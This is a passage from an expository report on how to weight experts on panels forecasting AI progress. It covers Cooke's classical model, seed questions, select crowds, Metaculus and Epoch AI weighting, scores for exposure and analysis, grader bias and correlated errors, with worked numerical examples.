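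Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) reduced the bias by splitting the seed questions in every possible way. For a study with ten questions, there are 1,022 ways to set the weights on some questions and test them on the others. Weighting came out ahead in 45 of 62 studies. The researchers also checked which forecast's median was closer to the true answer, and the weighted one won 74% of about 75 million comparisons. (The comparisons reuse the same experts and questions over and over, so the huge number adds less certainty than it suggests.)

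Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in Eggstaff's code and applied it to 33 newer studies, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each. They focused on splits that used 80% of the questions to set the weights and hid the rest for testing. The weighted forecast had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result like this would happen about one time in a thousand. The weighted forecast typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equally weighted one on the questions that had set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on the hidden questions. Across studies, the ratio ranged from less than 0.5 to more than 7.

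The weighted forecasts scored better overall because they were narrower. On hidden questions they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted forecasts, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. The test may understate this calibration gap. If a study has ten seed questions and uses eight to set the weights, the remaining two can hardly show whether a forecast is well calibrated. Colson and Cooke reply that this affects both methods equally, but it still makes a difference in calibration, the one measure on which equal weighting did better, harder to detect. An organiser who mainly wants her 90% ranges to contain the truth 90% of the time has less reason to use the weights.

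Cooke co-wrote much of this evidence, and most of it is based on scores he devised. Comparisons of medians are a useful check because the model isn't designed to optimise them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020) covers 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and again the medians of weighted forecasts were more accurate than those of equally weighted ones. Pooling the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median also gave better point forecasts than combining the experts' own medians, a finding that organisers can apply without using weights.

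Some organisers pool the experts' ranges by separately averaging their 5% points, 50% points and 95% points. Like the logarithmic pool, this can give a confident forecast of a date that none of the experts considers likely. Colson and Cooke report that forecasts made this way failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of the 33 studies.

Experts can also settle their differences by talking. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared the classical model, equal weights and a structured group discussion during the planning of a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and the discussion did best. The comparison used a single panel, so it is weak evidence about which method would do best elsewhere.

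### How many seed questions are enough?

Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. Williams and colleagues report that Bolger and Rowe calculated that an organiser would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. No AI panel could collect that many from each member. The paper drew several published replies and prompted a study by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues.

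Cooke's simulations suggest that the organiser doesn't need to detect small differences between experts. He considers an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With five seed questions, this expert has a 24% chance of outscoring someone who is perfectly calibrated. With ten, the chance falls to 14%. Real experts can differ even more than these two. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

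Milder overconfidence is much harder to spot. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time, his calibration score on five questions averages 0.41, compared with 0.50 for a perfectly calibrated expert. Both scores vary by about 0.25 from one set of questions to another, so chance variation mostly hides the difference. With ten questions, an organiser can identify many of the worst experts but can't rank the reasonably good ones, so the classical model's weights are more precise than the organiser's knowledge justifies.

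Removing the least accurate experts may still improve a panel a lot. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Suppose that a third of LEAP's original 339 experts are perfectly calibrated and that the other experts' 90% ranges contain the true answer only 60% of the time. If the organiser keeps only experts whose ranges contain at least nine of the answers to ten independent questions, a calibrated expert has a 74% chance of passing and an overconfident one has a 5% chance. About 83 calibrated and 10 overconfident experts would remain. The panel would be much better, although the organiser would also have removed about 30 calibrated experts. Real panels don't divide so neatly, and the test would work less well on one with many moderately overconfident members.

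Weighting experts by measured accuracy assumes that the differences between them last. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call the opposite view the "random expert hypothesis", under which some experts do better than others only because of passing circumstances. If it were true, weights set on some questions would be useless on others, so the results on hidden questions count against it. But the weighted forecasts did better on those tests by being narrower, and giving narrow ranges may simply be a habit, so the tests provide less evidence that good calibration lasts.

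A more direct approach is to select good forecasters and see how they do later. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues defend the use of past performance with data from a four-year forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. From the third year, they put the previous year's best performers into groups of their own, without telling them, and kept these groups the same size as the others. The tournament also shows a practical difficulty, since only eight of the 150 people who took part over the four years returned every year. When a forecaster leaves, the organiser can no longer use that person's track record and has none for the replacement.

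### Keeping the best few, or weighting by contribution

If ten questions are too few to set precise weights, the organiser could use them only to rank the forecasters. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) studied a method that ranks forecasters by recent accuracy and takes an equally weighted average of the top few, such as the top five. Across 90 data sets, this average was slightly more accurate than the average of the whole crowd.

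When experts share most of their errors, ignoring hundreds of them loses little accuracy. With the correlation of 0.7 from the earlier example, the error variance of the average forecast is 0.70 for all 339 experts and 0.76 for a random five. Five experts would beat the full panel if their individual error variances were just 8% lower than everyone else's. If the errors were independent, the full panel's variance would be 0.003 and a random five's would be 0.2, and no plausible amount of skill would let five experts beat the full panel.

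Superforecasters are a select crowd on a larger scale. Colson and Cooke point out that choosing them effectively gave zero weight to 98% of the participants in Philip Tetlock's forecasting project. However, organisers treated superforecasters differently after choosing them, so motivation and teamwork, as well as selection, may have contributed to the superforecasters' later accuracy.

Forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, show how selection can fail. On 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each, the five people with the best reputation scores were, as a group, less accurate than everyone else combined. A group of 30 top forecasters did better than the rest on questions with fewer than 200 participants, but no top group clearly beat the whole crowd. This may be partly because Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole life of a question, and five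 people update their forecasts less often than hundreds do, so the small group's forecast goes out of date. An expert panel that answers everything in the same week wouldn't have this problem. Reputation scores also partly reflected how much someone took part.

Budescu and Chen (2014) proposed instead to weight people by how much they improve the crowd's forecast. For each past question, the organiser scores the crowd's average forecast with and without each person. The organiser then averages each person's differences over many questions, drops everyone who made the crowd's forecast worse on average, and weights the others in proportion to their average improvement.

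In the earlier example, five experts gave an event a chance of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. If the event happens, their mean of 33% has a Brier score of 0.449. Without the expert who said 80%, the mean would be 21% and the score 0.620, so she contributed 0.171. Without the expert who said 5%, the score would improve to 0.360, so he contributed −0.089. An expert who always matches the crowd's average contributes zero, however accurate she is, because removing her doesn't change the average.

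Weighting experts by how much they improve the panel's forecast treats shared evidence more sensibly than the classical model does, since accurate experts who all repeat one report get little credit for agreeing. In Budescu and Chen's tests, it did better than equal weights and than weights based on individual accuracy alone. But an expert's contribution depends on who else was on the panel, so old contributions may no longer apply if many members join or leave. An expert can also get a large weight by being right against the crowd once or twice. The method therefore needs stable membership and many resolved questions, and a panel forecasting AI may have neither.

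### Where weighting has helped

Track records are of little use for telling apart forecasters with similar skill. The forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey have long track records, but weighting their forecasts rarely beat the simple average. Some methods did better on inflation, but Genre and colleagues (2013) had tried so many that some would beat the simple average by luck. After allowing for this, they cautioned against assuming that the gains would last.

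With language models, by contrast, researchers can ask thousands of seed questions and choose how much the panel's members differ. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) had models give probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Zheng and Zhang used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights. They replaced Cooke's calibration test with a simpler rule that makes each model's weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers.

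On the harder of two exams, weighting raised the combined accuracy of three similarly strong models from 86.0% to 88.0%, and that of seven models of mixed quality from 83.8% to 87.8%. On the easier exam, the gain was tiny for the three strong models and about two percentage points for the seven. Yet the best model in the mixed panel scored 88.0% alone on the harder exam, so the weights mostly offset the harm from including weaker models. The seed questions came from the same exams as the test questions, a much closer match than an organiser of human experts can expect.

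Metaculus has scored two ways of combining forecasts of real events, including some about AI. Its Community Prediction is a median of everyone's forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to forecasters with good track records and also pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. Across 1,710 resolved questions, the Metaculus Prediction was slightly more accurate just before resolution, with an average Brier score of 0.087 against 0.092 for the Community Prediction. The gap was wider a year before resolution, at 0.111 against 0.145 on the 334 questions that had been open that long.

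The difference was larger on AI questions. Just before resolution, the formula scored 0.128 and the ordinary crowd 0.198 on 46 questions. Six months earlier, the scores were 0.119 and 0.240 on 21 questions, so the ordinary crowd did barely better than someone who always says 50%. This is the most direct evidence that weighting can improve forecasts about AI, but 21 questions is a small sample, and a few surprising events could account for much of the gap. The formula was also proprietary and made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the weights and how much from extremizing.

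### Seed questions about AI

To use the classical model on an AI panel, an organiser needs perhaps ten quantities that will become known within a year or so. LEAP's questions include some suitable quantities, such as the top score on a set of programming problems and the value of leading AI companies per employee. LEAP's published forecasts of quantities give the 25%, 50% and 75% points rather than the 5%, 50% and 95% points. The same formula works if the organiser expects a quarter of the answers to fall in each of the four bins these points create, although quartiles reveal less about whether experts allow for extreme outcomes.

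The organiser could save time by asking about things that have already happened. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) set weights for eight experts on the US steel industry using nine questions whose answers were in official statistics. This works less well for AI, because anyone who follows the field may remember last year's benchmark scores, and the test would then reward memory. Questions about the future avoid this problem, but the organiser has to wait for the answers before setting any weights.

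Questions about benchmark scores can quickly stop being useful for measuring forecasters' accuracy. On one set of LiveCodeBench Pro problems, a model reached the median LEAP expert's forecast for 2030 shortly after the survey closed. Once the best systems score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer separate good forecasters from bad ones. Each question can also be used only once, because new panel members can look up the answer. Company revenues and spending on computer chips have no upper limit, and companies report many of these figures every quarter, so an organiser can keep asking about them. But these questions may test knowledge of business more than knowledge of AI.

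Experts' skill can also become outdated, because someone who forecast last year's scores well may have done so by knowing last year's systems well. The organiser could count only recent questions, but that leaves fewer of them, and with five questions a badly overconfident expert beats a perfectly calibrated one almost a quarter of the time.

A less obvious problem is that the calibration score assumes the questions are independent, and AI questions are not. If progress is faster than expected for a year, results on many benchmarks will be higher than expected. Suppose an expert is slightly too pessimistic about the general pace, and the answers to ten benchmark questions fall 0, 2, 3 and 5 times in her bins. Her calibration score is 0.0006, and she will almost certainly get no weight, because the formula treats the five answers in her top bin as separate mistakes even though they share one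 cause. A rival who was too optimistic would score very well that year and might score very badly after a slow one. To reduce this risk, the organiser should spread the questions over several years and mix benchmarks with quantities that depend on other things, such as company finances, energy use, new laws and surveys of how many people use AI.

However, mixing subjects creates another difficulty, because experts are rarely good at everything. In the steel study, weights ranged from less than 0.001 to 0.299. The expert with the highest weight apparently got a target question wrong, saying that less than half of the country's pig iron goes into a certain type of furnace. The other seven correctly said that most of it does. That expert's high weight made the pooled forecast vague on a point that almost everyone on the panel knew. Dong and colleagues suggest giving each expert a separate weight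 for each area of expertise, but that would take more seed questions. The same could happen on an AI panel if seed questions about benchmarks gave a machine-learning researcher most of the weight on a question about employment or regulation.

Cooke and Goossens leave the organiser to judge whether the seed questions are relevant to the target questions. They cite evidence that performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. Next year's benchmark scores seem relevant to the scores two years later. They are less clearly relevant to the date of AGI, and their relevance to the risk of a catastrophe is even harder to establish. If no suitable seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise the organiser to abandon performance-based weights and pursue another goal, such as surveying the experts' opinions.

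## Weights for exposure to frontier AI and for quality of analysis

An organiser without suitable seed questions can still weight experts unequally by using something observable now as a stand-in for accuracy. For a panel on AI, two candidates are experts' exposure to the most advanced systems and the quality of their written analysis. No AI panel appears to publish a forecast weighted by both, so the evidence comes from separate tests of each, mostly in other fields.

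Stand-ins are especially attractive for yes-or-no questions. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) explains that an organiser needs many more seed questions to measure accuracy from probabilities than from the ranges used in the classical model. People who collect probabilities therefore often skip seed questions to avoid tiring the experts.

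### Scoring exposure

An expert's job is the easiest thing to score. An organiser might give 5 points to researchers at companies that train frontier models, 3 to academics who run experiments on released models, and 1 to people who only read about AI. But job titles are a crude measure of exposure. A company's lawyers and its model trainers have the same employer, and an outside safety tester may have seen more unreleased systems than either. The choice of points also matters a great deal. If the 20 original LEAP experts from the five leading companies got 5 points each and everyone else got 1, their share of the weight would rise from 6% to 24%.

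Access to unreleased models is closer to what the organiser cares about. Someone who has seen a new model's benchmark results before publication knows part of the answer to a question about this year's top score. But this advantage disappears when the company releases the model, and it may not help at all with a question about 2040. It would therefore make sense to score exposure separately for each question, or at least for short-range and long-range questions. The organiser would usually have to rely on experts' own reports of what they have seen, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from disclosing it.

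An analyst could also count the hours each forecaster has spent using frontier AI. People probably learn more from their first hundred hours with a system than from their tenth hundred, so a reasonable scale might give 1 point for 10 hours, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. Heavy users know what current systems can and can't do, which helps them forecast how many people will adopt the systems. It is less clear that heavy use helps them forecast how fast the systems will improve.

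Research on specialists gives only limited support for weighting by exposure. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting another kind of slow political change. Specialist knowledge can evidently help with long-range forecasts, though an organiser can't assume that it will help on a given subject. (The record of AI experts against superforecasters is a more direct test.)

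### Scoring analysis

To score analysis, the organiser can ask graders to read each expert's explanation without seeing the expert's name or employer. The graders could use a rubric from psychologists who study political reasoning, which measures "integrative complexity" from 1 to 7. A text scores 1 if it treats the question as simply right or wrong, 3 if it develops at least two perspectives, and 7 if it explains how different considerations interact or trade off.

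*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the integrative complexity scale with a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that North Korea had fired short-range missiles in May, had no fear of testing and would probably test again. Software that estimates integrative complexity gave this explanation a score of 1.5. The scale doesn't measure whether the facts are right, so an explanation that misdescribes an AI benchmark could still get a high score for balance. An AI panel would therefore need graders who know the subject.

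Counting distinct reasons takes less judgment. Hanea and colleagues describe the repliCATS project, in which trained coders used a manual to label the reasons in each participant's comments. The organiser can give more weight to people who offer more separate reasons, although ten weak reasons would count for more than one decisive reason. A knowledge quiz takes even less work, because the organiser can give it once and mark it automatically. The repliCATS quiz covered statistics and research methods. An AI version might ask how a benchmark works or what a scaling law predicts, but it wouldn't test how experts use what they know.

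Grading explanations takes a long time on a large panel. If 339 experts each explain their answers to ten questions, and three graders each spend two minutes on every explanation, the grading takes about 340 hours in total. More than one grader is needed because graders will disagree with one another.

### Both weights on the five-expert panel

Suppose an organiser has scored the five experts from the earlier example. The scores, like the forecasts, are invented.

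| Forecast | Exposure (1–5) | Analysis (1–5) | Product | Share of weight using the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8% |
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 6 | 13% |
| 20% | 3 | 5 | 15 | 31% |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 17% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 15 | 31% |

The organiser can combine the two scores by multiplying or adding them. An expert with scores of 5 and 1 gets 5 points from multiplication, while one with two 3s gets 9. With addition, both get 6. Multiplication therefore suits an organiser who thinks exposure and sound reasoning are each of little use without the other. To turn points into weights, she divides each expert's points by the panel's total.

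| Weights | Weighted mean | Weighted median | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Exposure only | 46% | 50% | 4.1 |
| Analysis only | 29% | 20% | 4.6 |
| Product | 41% | 20% | 4.1 |
| Sum | 37% | 20% | 4.8 |

The weighted mean minus the plain mean equals the covariance between the scores and the forecasts, divided by the average score. If the scores were uncorrelated with the forecasts, both means would be 33%. In this panel, exposure rises with the forecasts, so weighting by exposure raises the mean. Analysis scores tend to be lower for experts with high forecasts, so weighting by analysis lowers it.

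*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares forecasts by academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected US economic growth of 2.5% a year. Giving more weight to the AI companies' employees would presumably make little difference to a combined forecast on such a question.

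The effective number of experts under the product weights is 4.1, so the weighting reduces the benefit of averaging about as much as losing one of the five members would. The effective number can replace n in the earlier formula for the error variance of an average, ρ + (1 − ρ) / n. With a correlation of 0.7, the product weights raise the variance from 0.76 to 0.77. Even slightly useful scores could make up for this increase. The effective number measures only how concentrated the weights are, so it would still be 4.1 if the organiser had assigned the same five weights to the wrong people.

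The result is sensitive to individual scores. If the organiser learns that the expert who said 80% works at a leading company but has never used an unreleased model, and cuts that expert's exposure score from 5 to 3, the product-weighted mean falls from 41% to 36%. The median can shift even more, because with the original scores, experts at or below 20% hold only 25 of the 48 points. If the graders had given the expert at 20% a 4 for analysis instead of a 5, the median would jump to 50%, while the mean would rise only to 43%.

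The numbering of the scale also affects the weighted mean. If exposure runs from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, with the experts in the same order and the same distance apart, the product-weighted mean is 48% and the least exposed expert has no weight. Researchers may be able to establish with a rubric that one expert has more exposure than another, but not that she deserves exactly twice the weight.

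Whether 41% is better than 33% depends on the event's true probability, q. A forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same for both forecasts, so the forecast closer to q has the better expected score. The midpoint between the two is about 37%, so 41% is the better forecast only if q is above that. The weights improve the expected score by 0.021 if q is 50% and worsen it by 0.028 if q is 20%.

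The outcome of one event is very weak evidence about which case applies. Even if the true probability were 50% every time, the organiser would need about 60 independent questions like this one for the expected improvement to be twice its standard error. With that many resolved questions, she could measure the experts' accuracy directly and would have less need for a stand-in for it.

### Does good reasoning predict accuracy?

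Karvetski and colleagues looked for features that accurate forecasters' written explanations share. One is the use of comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often an event happens. On the North Korean question, one forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which gives a starting point for estimating a probability. The researchers trained software on 200 explanations from a 2019 tournament to recognise the use of comparison classes. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52, so it measured this habit only roughly.

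The first test used 27,507 explanations by 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Forecasters who used more comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation with accuracy was 0.20 for "dialectical complexity", the part of integrative complexity that involves weighing conflicting views. It was only 0.11 for giving several reasons for the same conclusion, about the same as for writing more words (0.12). This is a reason to doubt rubrics that score explanations by the number of reasons, regardless of whether any of them oppose the conclusion.

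The correlations were higher in the second test, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. This test used the tournament from which Tetlock's project selected its superforecasters. However, the sample mixed superforecasters, who worked in teams and wrote long explanations, with untrained people who worked alone and wrote short ones. Part of the correlation must come from differences between these groups. An AI panel of only experts would probably vary less, so the same features might predict less.

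A correlation of 0.32 is useful but weak. If both measures are normally distributed and the organiser picks two forecasters at random, the one who uses more comparison classes will be more accurate about 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.18, this falls to 56%. The organiser can learn even less about a forecaster from a single explanation. Karvetski and colleagues fitted a model to tell explanations by superforecaster teams from those by ordinary trained teams. Given one of each, the model would correctly identify the superforecasters' explanation 64% of the time, even on the texts it was fitted to.

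Most of these forecasters didn't know that anyone would study their prose, but experts who know that graders will set their weights have a reason to write for the graders. In an experiment in the tournament's fourth year, the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged by how well their explanations followed a set of reasoning guidelines. This added about 21 words to an explanation but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for teamwork. Longer explanations tended to score higher for both comparison classes and complexity, which suggests that experts could raise their grades by writing more without forecasting much better.

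### A direct test of the weights

The most relevant evidence comes from studies that construct weighted forecasts and score them, because a feature can predict accuracy and still be a poor basis for weights. Hanea and colleagues did this with data from a two-day workshop in the Netherlands in 2019. The 25 participants were mostly postgraduate students and early-career researchers in psychology and behavioural science. They estimated the probability that each of 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The repeat studies were already complete, so Hanea and colleagues could score the answers.

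Each participant investigated a finding, gave a private estimate with reasons, discussed it with the group and then gave a second estimate. Each estimate had a best guess, a lower bound and an upper bound. The researchers compared 21 pooling methods, including some that weighted participants based on their distinct reasons, the length of their comments, their quiz results, the narrowness of their intervals or how well they said they understood the finding.

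The weights based on reasons did badly on the Brier score compared with the other methods. This is surprising, because an earlier analysis of the same data had found that people who gave more distinct reasons were more accurate on average. One explanation the researchers offer is that participants discussed the findings face to face and may not have bothered to type all their reasons. If so, the coders were partly measuring how fully participants wrote down their reasons. A panel forecasting AI entirely online might avoid this problem, but busy experts may also leave out their best reasons.

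Four of the five methods with the best Brier scores used the width of participants' intervals, for example by giving more weight to people with narrower ones. The researchers also tried comparing each interval with the same person's usual width, so that habitually confident people would get no advantage, but this made almost no difference. Methods based on intervals again did fairly well on a separate set of 155 geopolitical and economic questions.

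Average Brier scores on the 25 findings differed little between methods, ranging from 0.11 to 0.15. Most methods beat the simple mean and the median, but one of the best was an equally weighted mean that the researchers had extremized. This method had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose the amount of extremizing that worked best on questions whose answers they knew. Still, an organiser might gain as much by adjusting the panel's average as by weighting its members differently. Hanea and colleagues conclude that it is "not clear" whether weighting by such stand-ins is worthwhile, and they doubt that their results justify asking experts to take a quiz. With only 25 findings, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

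### Knowledge, effort and confidence

The tournament that produced the superforecasters also shows which traits go with accuracy. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast up to 199 events over two years. Higher scores on each trait went with lower Brier scores, which indicate better accuracy. The correlations were −0.18 and −0.20 for two political knowledge quizzes, −0.23 for a pattern recognition test and −0.10 for open-mindedness. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, so they explained about a tenth of the variance in accuracy.

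Forecasters' behavior during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than their personal characteristics did. Forecast error had a correlation of −0.49 with how often forecasters updated their answers and −0.30 with how long they spent on a question before answering. Together, the two measures had a multiple correlation of 0.54 with accuracy. But frequent updating helped mainly because later forecasts can use later news, and its benefit disappeared when the researchers counted only each person's first forecast. If the experts on an AI panel answer each question only once, the organizers therefore can't use updating frequency, the best predictor in the study, although they could still record how long each expert spends on an answer.

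In the same data, a short track record predicted later accuracy. The researchers ranked forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when participants had answered about 15 of them on average. The top 100 stayed ahead of the bottom 100 by about half a standard deviation for the rest of the two years. An organiser who can wait for even 15 suitable questions to resolve may learn more from them than from personality tests.

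Time spent is also central to Eli Lifland's case for discounting shallow forecasts about AI. Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with strong results on Metaculus and in other contests. In 2022 the team put a risk from AI at 25%, about ten times a comparable Metaculus forecast. Lifland said he gave little weight to Metaculus forecasts about AI. He argued that the site rewards people for shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Joseph Carlsmith's long report on the danger of power-seeking AI. He also objected that anyone can join Metaculus, whereas Samotsvety selects its members.

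The design of forecasting tournaments supports part of his argument. *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that nearly all tournaments have at least 30 questions, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. Few people can spend ten hours on each question. Some elite forecasters reported spending more time preparing a talk than answering a typical question in a tournament with large prizes. Organisers therefore have to choose between asking enough questions to identify skilled forecasters and asking few enough that forecasters can analyse each one in depth.

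But deeper study would not necessarily bring the crowd closer to Samotsvety's 25%. Someone who reads a report arguing that a risk is serious learns its arguments, but may also be swayed because nobody has written an equally long report on the other side. The objection about selection is weaker, since small groups of top forecasters on Metaculus have not clearly beaten the whole crowd. Lifland was also defending his own team's forecast against a rival, and by one account his individual accuracy on Metaculus was about the same as the crowd's.

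Responses can also be weighted by how confident experts say they are. The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls more than 80 economists (*US Economic Experts Panel*). Each economist says how strongly they agree with a statement and how confident they are. In one poll, the center asked whether AI would substantially raise income growth in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years, and whether it would substantially raise unemployment there over the same period. It published the responses both unweighted and weighted by confidence.

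Suppose three economists agree with a statement, with confidence of 4, 5 and 6, and two disagree, both with confidence of 9. Agreement is 60% unweighted but 15 / 33, or 45%, when weighted by confidence, so weighting reverses the majority. Readers can see the reversal if both results are published, but they can't check whether the confident economists are right. The Clark Center calls an effect "substantial" if it makes a difference that matters for the behaviour involved, and people could disagree about that even after ten years. Respondents can also claim high confidence without penalty. The workshop results on interval widths suggest that confidence contains some information, but giving narrow intervals would not have increased the weight of those participants' answers.

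### How large should the weights be?

None of these studies supports the large differences in weight in the five-expert example. If the organiser ignores correlations between experts' errors, each expert's best weight is inversely proportional to the variance of their errors. Giving the most exposed expert five times the weight of the least exposed one therefore implies that the most exposed expert's error variance is a fifth of the least exposed expert's.

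A more realistic calculation might assume that experts' error variances differ from the average by about 30% (one standard deviation), and that exposure correlates with them at −0.3. An expert whose exposure is two standard deviations above average would then have an expected error variance 18% below average, and an expert whose exposure is two standard deviations below average would have an expected error variance 18% above average. The first expert should get about 1.4 times the weight of the second. If the five experts are spread evenly over this range, weighting by exposure raises their mean from 33% to 37%, instead of to 46%. Even this may be too much, because the correlation is borrowed from research on reasoning and personal traits, and nobody seems to have measured it for exposure to frontier AI.

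### Epoch AI's weights on published timelines

The nearest precedent in AI is a 2023 review in which Epoch AI staff weighted published forecasts of when transformative or general AI would arrive. Five forecasts came from explicit models and five from people's overall judgment. Eight staff members estimated the probability that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and that each forecaster who relied on judgment was well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI rescaled each person's answers to sum to one and averaged them across the eight.

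Samotsvety received 0.40 of the weight among the judgment-based forecasts and Metaculus 0.23. Ajeya Cotra, who had built one of the models, received 0.17, and the writer Holden Karnofsky 0.12. AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers received the least, 0.08. The survey had 738 respondents and Samotsvety's forecast had eight contributors, so each contributor had more than 400 times as much influence as each respondent. Epoch AI attributes the high weights on Samotsvety and Metaculus to its staff's familiarity with both and trust in their forecasting ability. The weights were therefore partly an informal judgment of track record, and they weren't higher for greater exposure to frontier AI.

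The weighting made little difference. The weighted forecast gave a 57% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050, and the same five forecasts with equal weights give 53%. Any one of the eight staff members' weights alone would give between 54% and 59%, because the heavily weighted forecasts were already close together.

The weights mattered much more for the models. Cotra's model, which estimates when companies could afford the computing power that brain-like intelligence would require, gave a 47% chance by 2050. A model based mainly on how long AI researchers had gone without success gave 11%. Their average weights were 0.50 and 0.28 respectively. The combined chance by 2050 was 27%, but would be 20% if all five models had equal weights. One staff member's weights alone would give 16% and another's 41%, although they were colleagues at one small organisation evaluating the same documents.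 Epoch AI warns that the combined model-based dates are sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the pooling rule.

Epoch AI's literature review of transformative AI timelines pooled model-based and judgment-based forecasts differently. For the models, it took a weighted mean of the probabilities, treating each weight as roughly the chance that the model's assumptions are right. For the judgments, it took a weighted geometric mean of odds, since each forecaster had presumably already considered all the evidence. The median date was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. A reader of Sevilla's *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023), the post that announced the review, asked how much weight each kind of forecast should get. Epoch AI's staff had assigned weights only within each kind, so the review has no combined date.

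### Graders who reward agreement

Graders may score an argument highly because they agree with its conclusion. Among the eight staff in Epoch AI's review, those who gave more weight to Cotra's model also tended to give more weight to her personal forecast (the correlation was 0.61). Some correlation is reasonable, because Cotra based her forecast on the model. But the same pattern would appear if some staff expected AI to arrive soon and gave high scores to any model or forecast that agreed, and the weights alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

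A small bias of this kind could outweigh the differences in quality that the organiser wants to measure. Suppose sceptical graders of the five-expert panel add one point to the analysis scores of the two experts with the lowest forecasts and subtract one point from those of the two with the highest. The product-weighted mean then falls from 41% to 33%, which is also the equal-weighted mean. If the graders have the opposite bias, it rises to 47%.

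Hiding the forecast from graders helps only a little, because a careful explanation usually makes the conclusion obvious. A better precaution is to record graders' own forecasts first and check whether they give higher scores to experts who agree with them. The organiser can also choose graders with different views and average their scores, so that their biases partly cancel out. But this may not be possible if almost everyone qualified to grade arguments about frontier AI has similar views. Counting reasons and marking quizzes are less open to this bias, but neither showed much benefit in the direct test.

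### Shared assumptions among exposed experts

People who work at the same few companies see the same internal results, talk to each other and may share beliefs about how AI progress works. Their forecasts can each be better informed than an outsider's and still add less to the panel. (Many also have a financial stake in AI, which is a separate problem.)

Suppose a panel has five company employees and five outsiders. Each employee's errors have a variance of 0.8 and each outsider's have a variance of 1, so the employees are individually more accurate. But the correlation between any two employees' errors is 0.9, compared with 0.5 between two outsiders and 0.4 between an employee and an outsider. The employees' average forecast therefore has an error variance of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the outsiders' average. The weighting that minimises the panel's error variance gives the employees 39%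 of the total weight, compared with 50% under equal weighting. If the organiser instead doubles each employee's weight because of their exposure to frontier AI, the panel's error variance rises from 0.51 under equal weighting to 0.55.

If the employees' errors were less correlated, giving them extra weight would help. An organiser rarely knows these correlations, but she could estimate them from resolved questions by checking whether experts exposed to frontier AI tend to be wrong in the same direction. She could also limit the total weight given to any one company's employees, which would keep some benefit from inside knowledge without letting that company's assumptions dominate the forecast.

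It is also hard to tell whether exposure changes people's forecasts or whether people with certain forecasts seek exposure. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon has more reason to join a frontier AI company than someone who expects little from it. In the five-expert example, the most exposed expert gave the highest forecast, but she may have believed the same thing before she saw an unreleased model. A long-running panel such as LEAP could investigate this by comparing experts' forecasts before and after they join or leave these companies. If forecasts rise soon after people gain access to unreleased systems, those people have probably learned something or absorbed their colleagues' views, and researchers could tell which only after the forecast questions resolve.

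## Anonymity, incentives and conflicts of interest

An organiser who weights experts needs information about them that they may want to keep private. An engineer at an AI company might agree to forecast only if her employer never learns her answers, and a professor might not want a public record of his mistakes. Promises of privacy therefore limit which weights an organiser can use. The weights can also change the forecasts, because experts who know how the organiser will judge them can adjust their answers.

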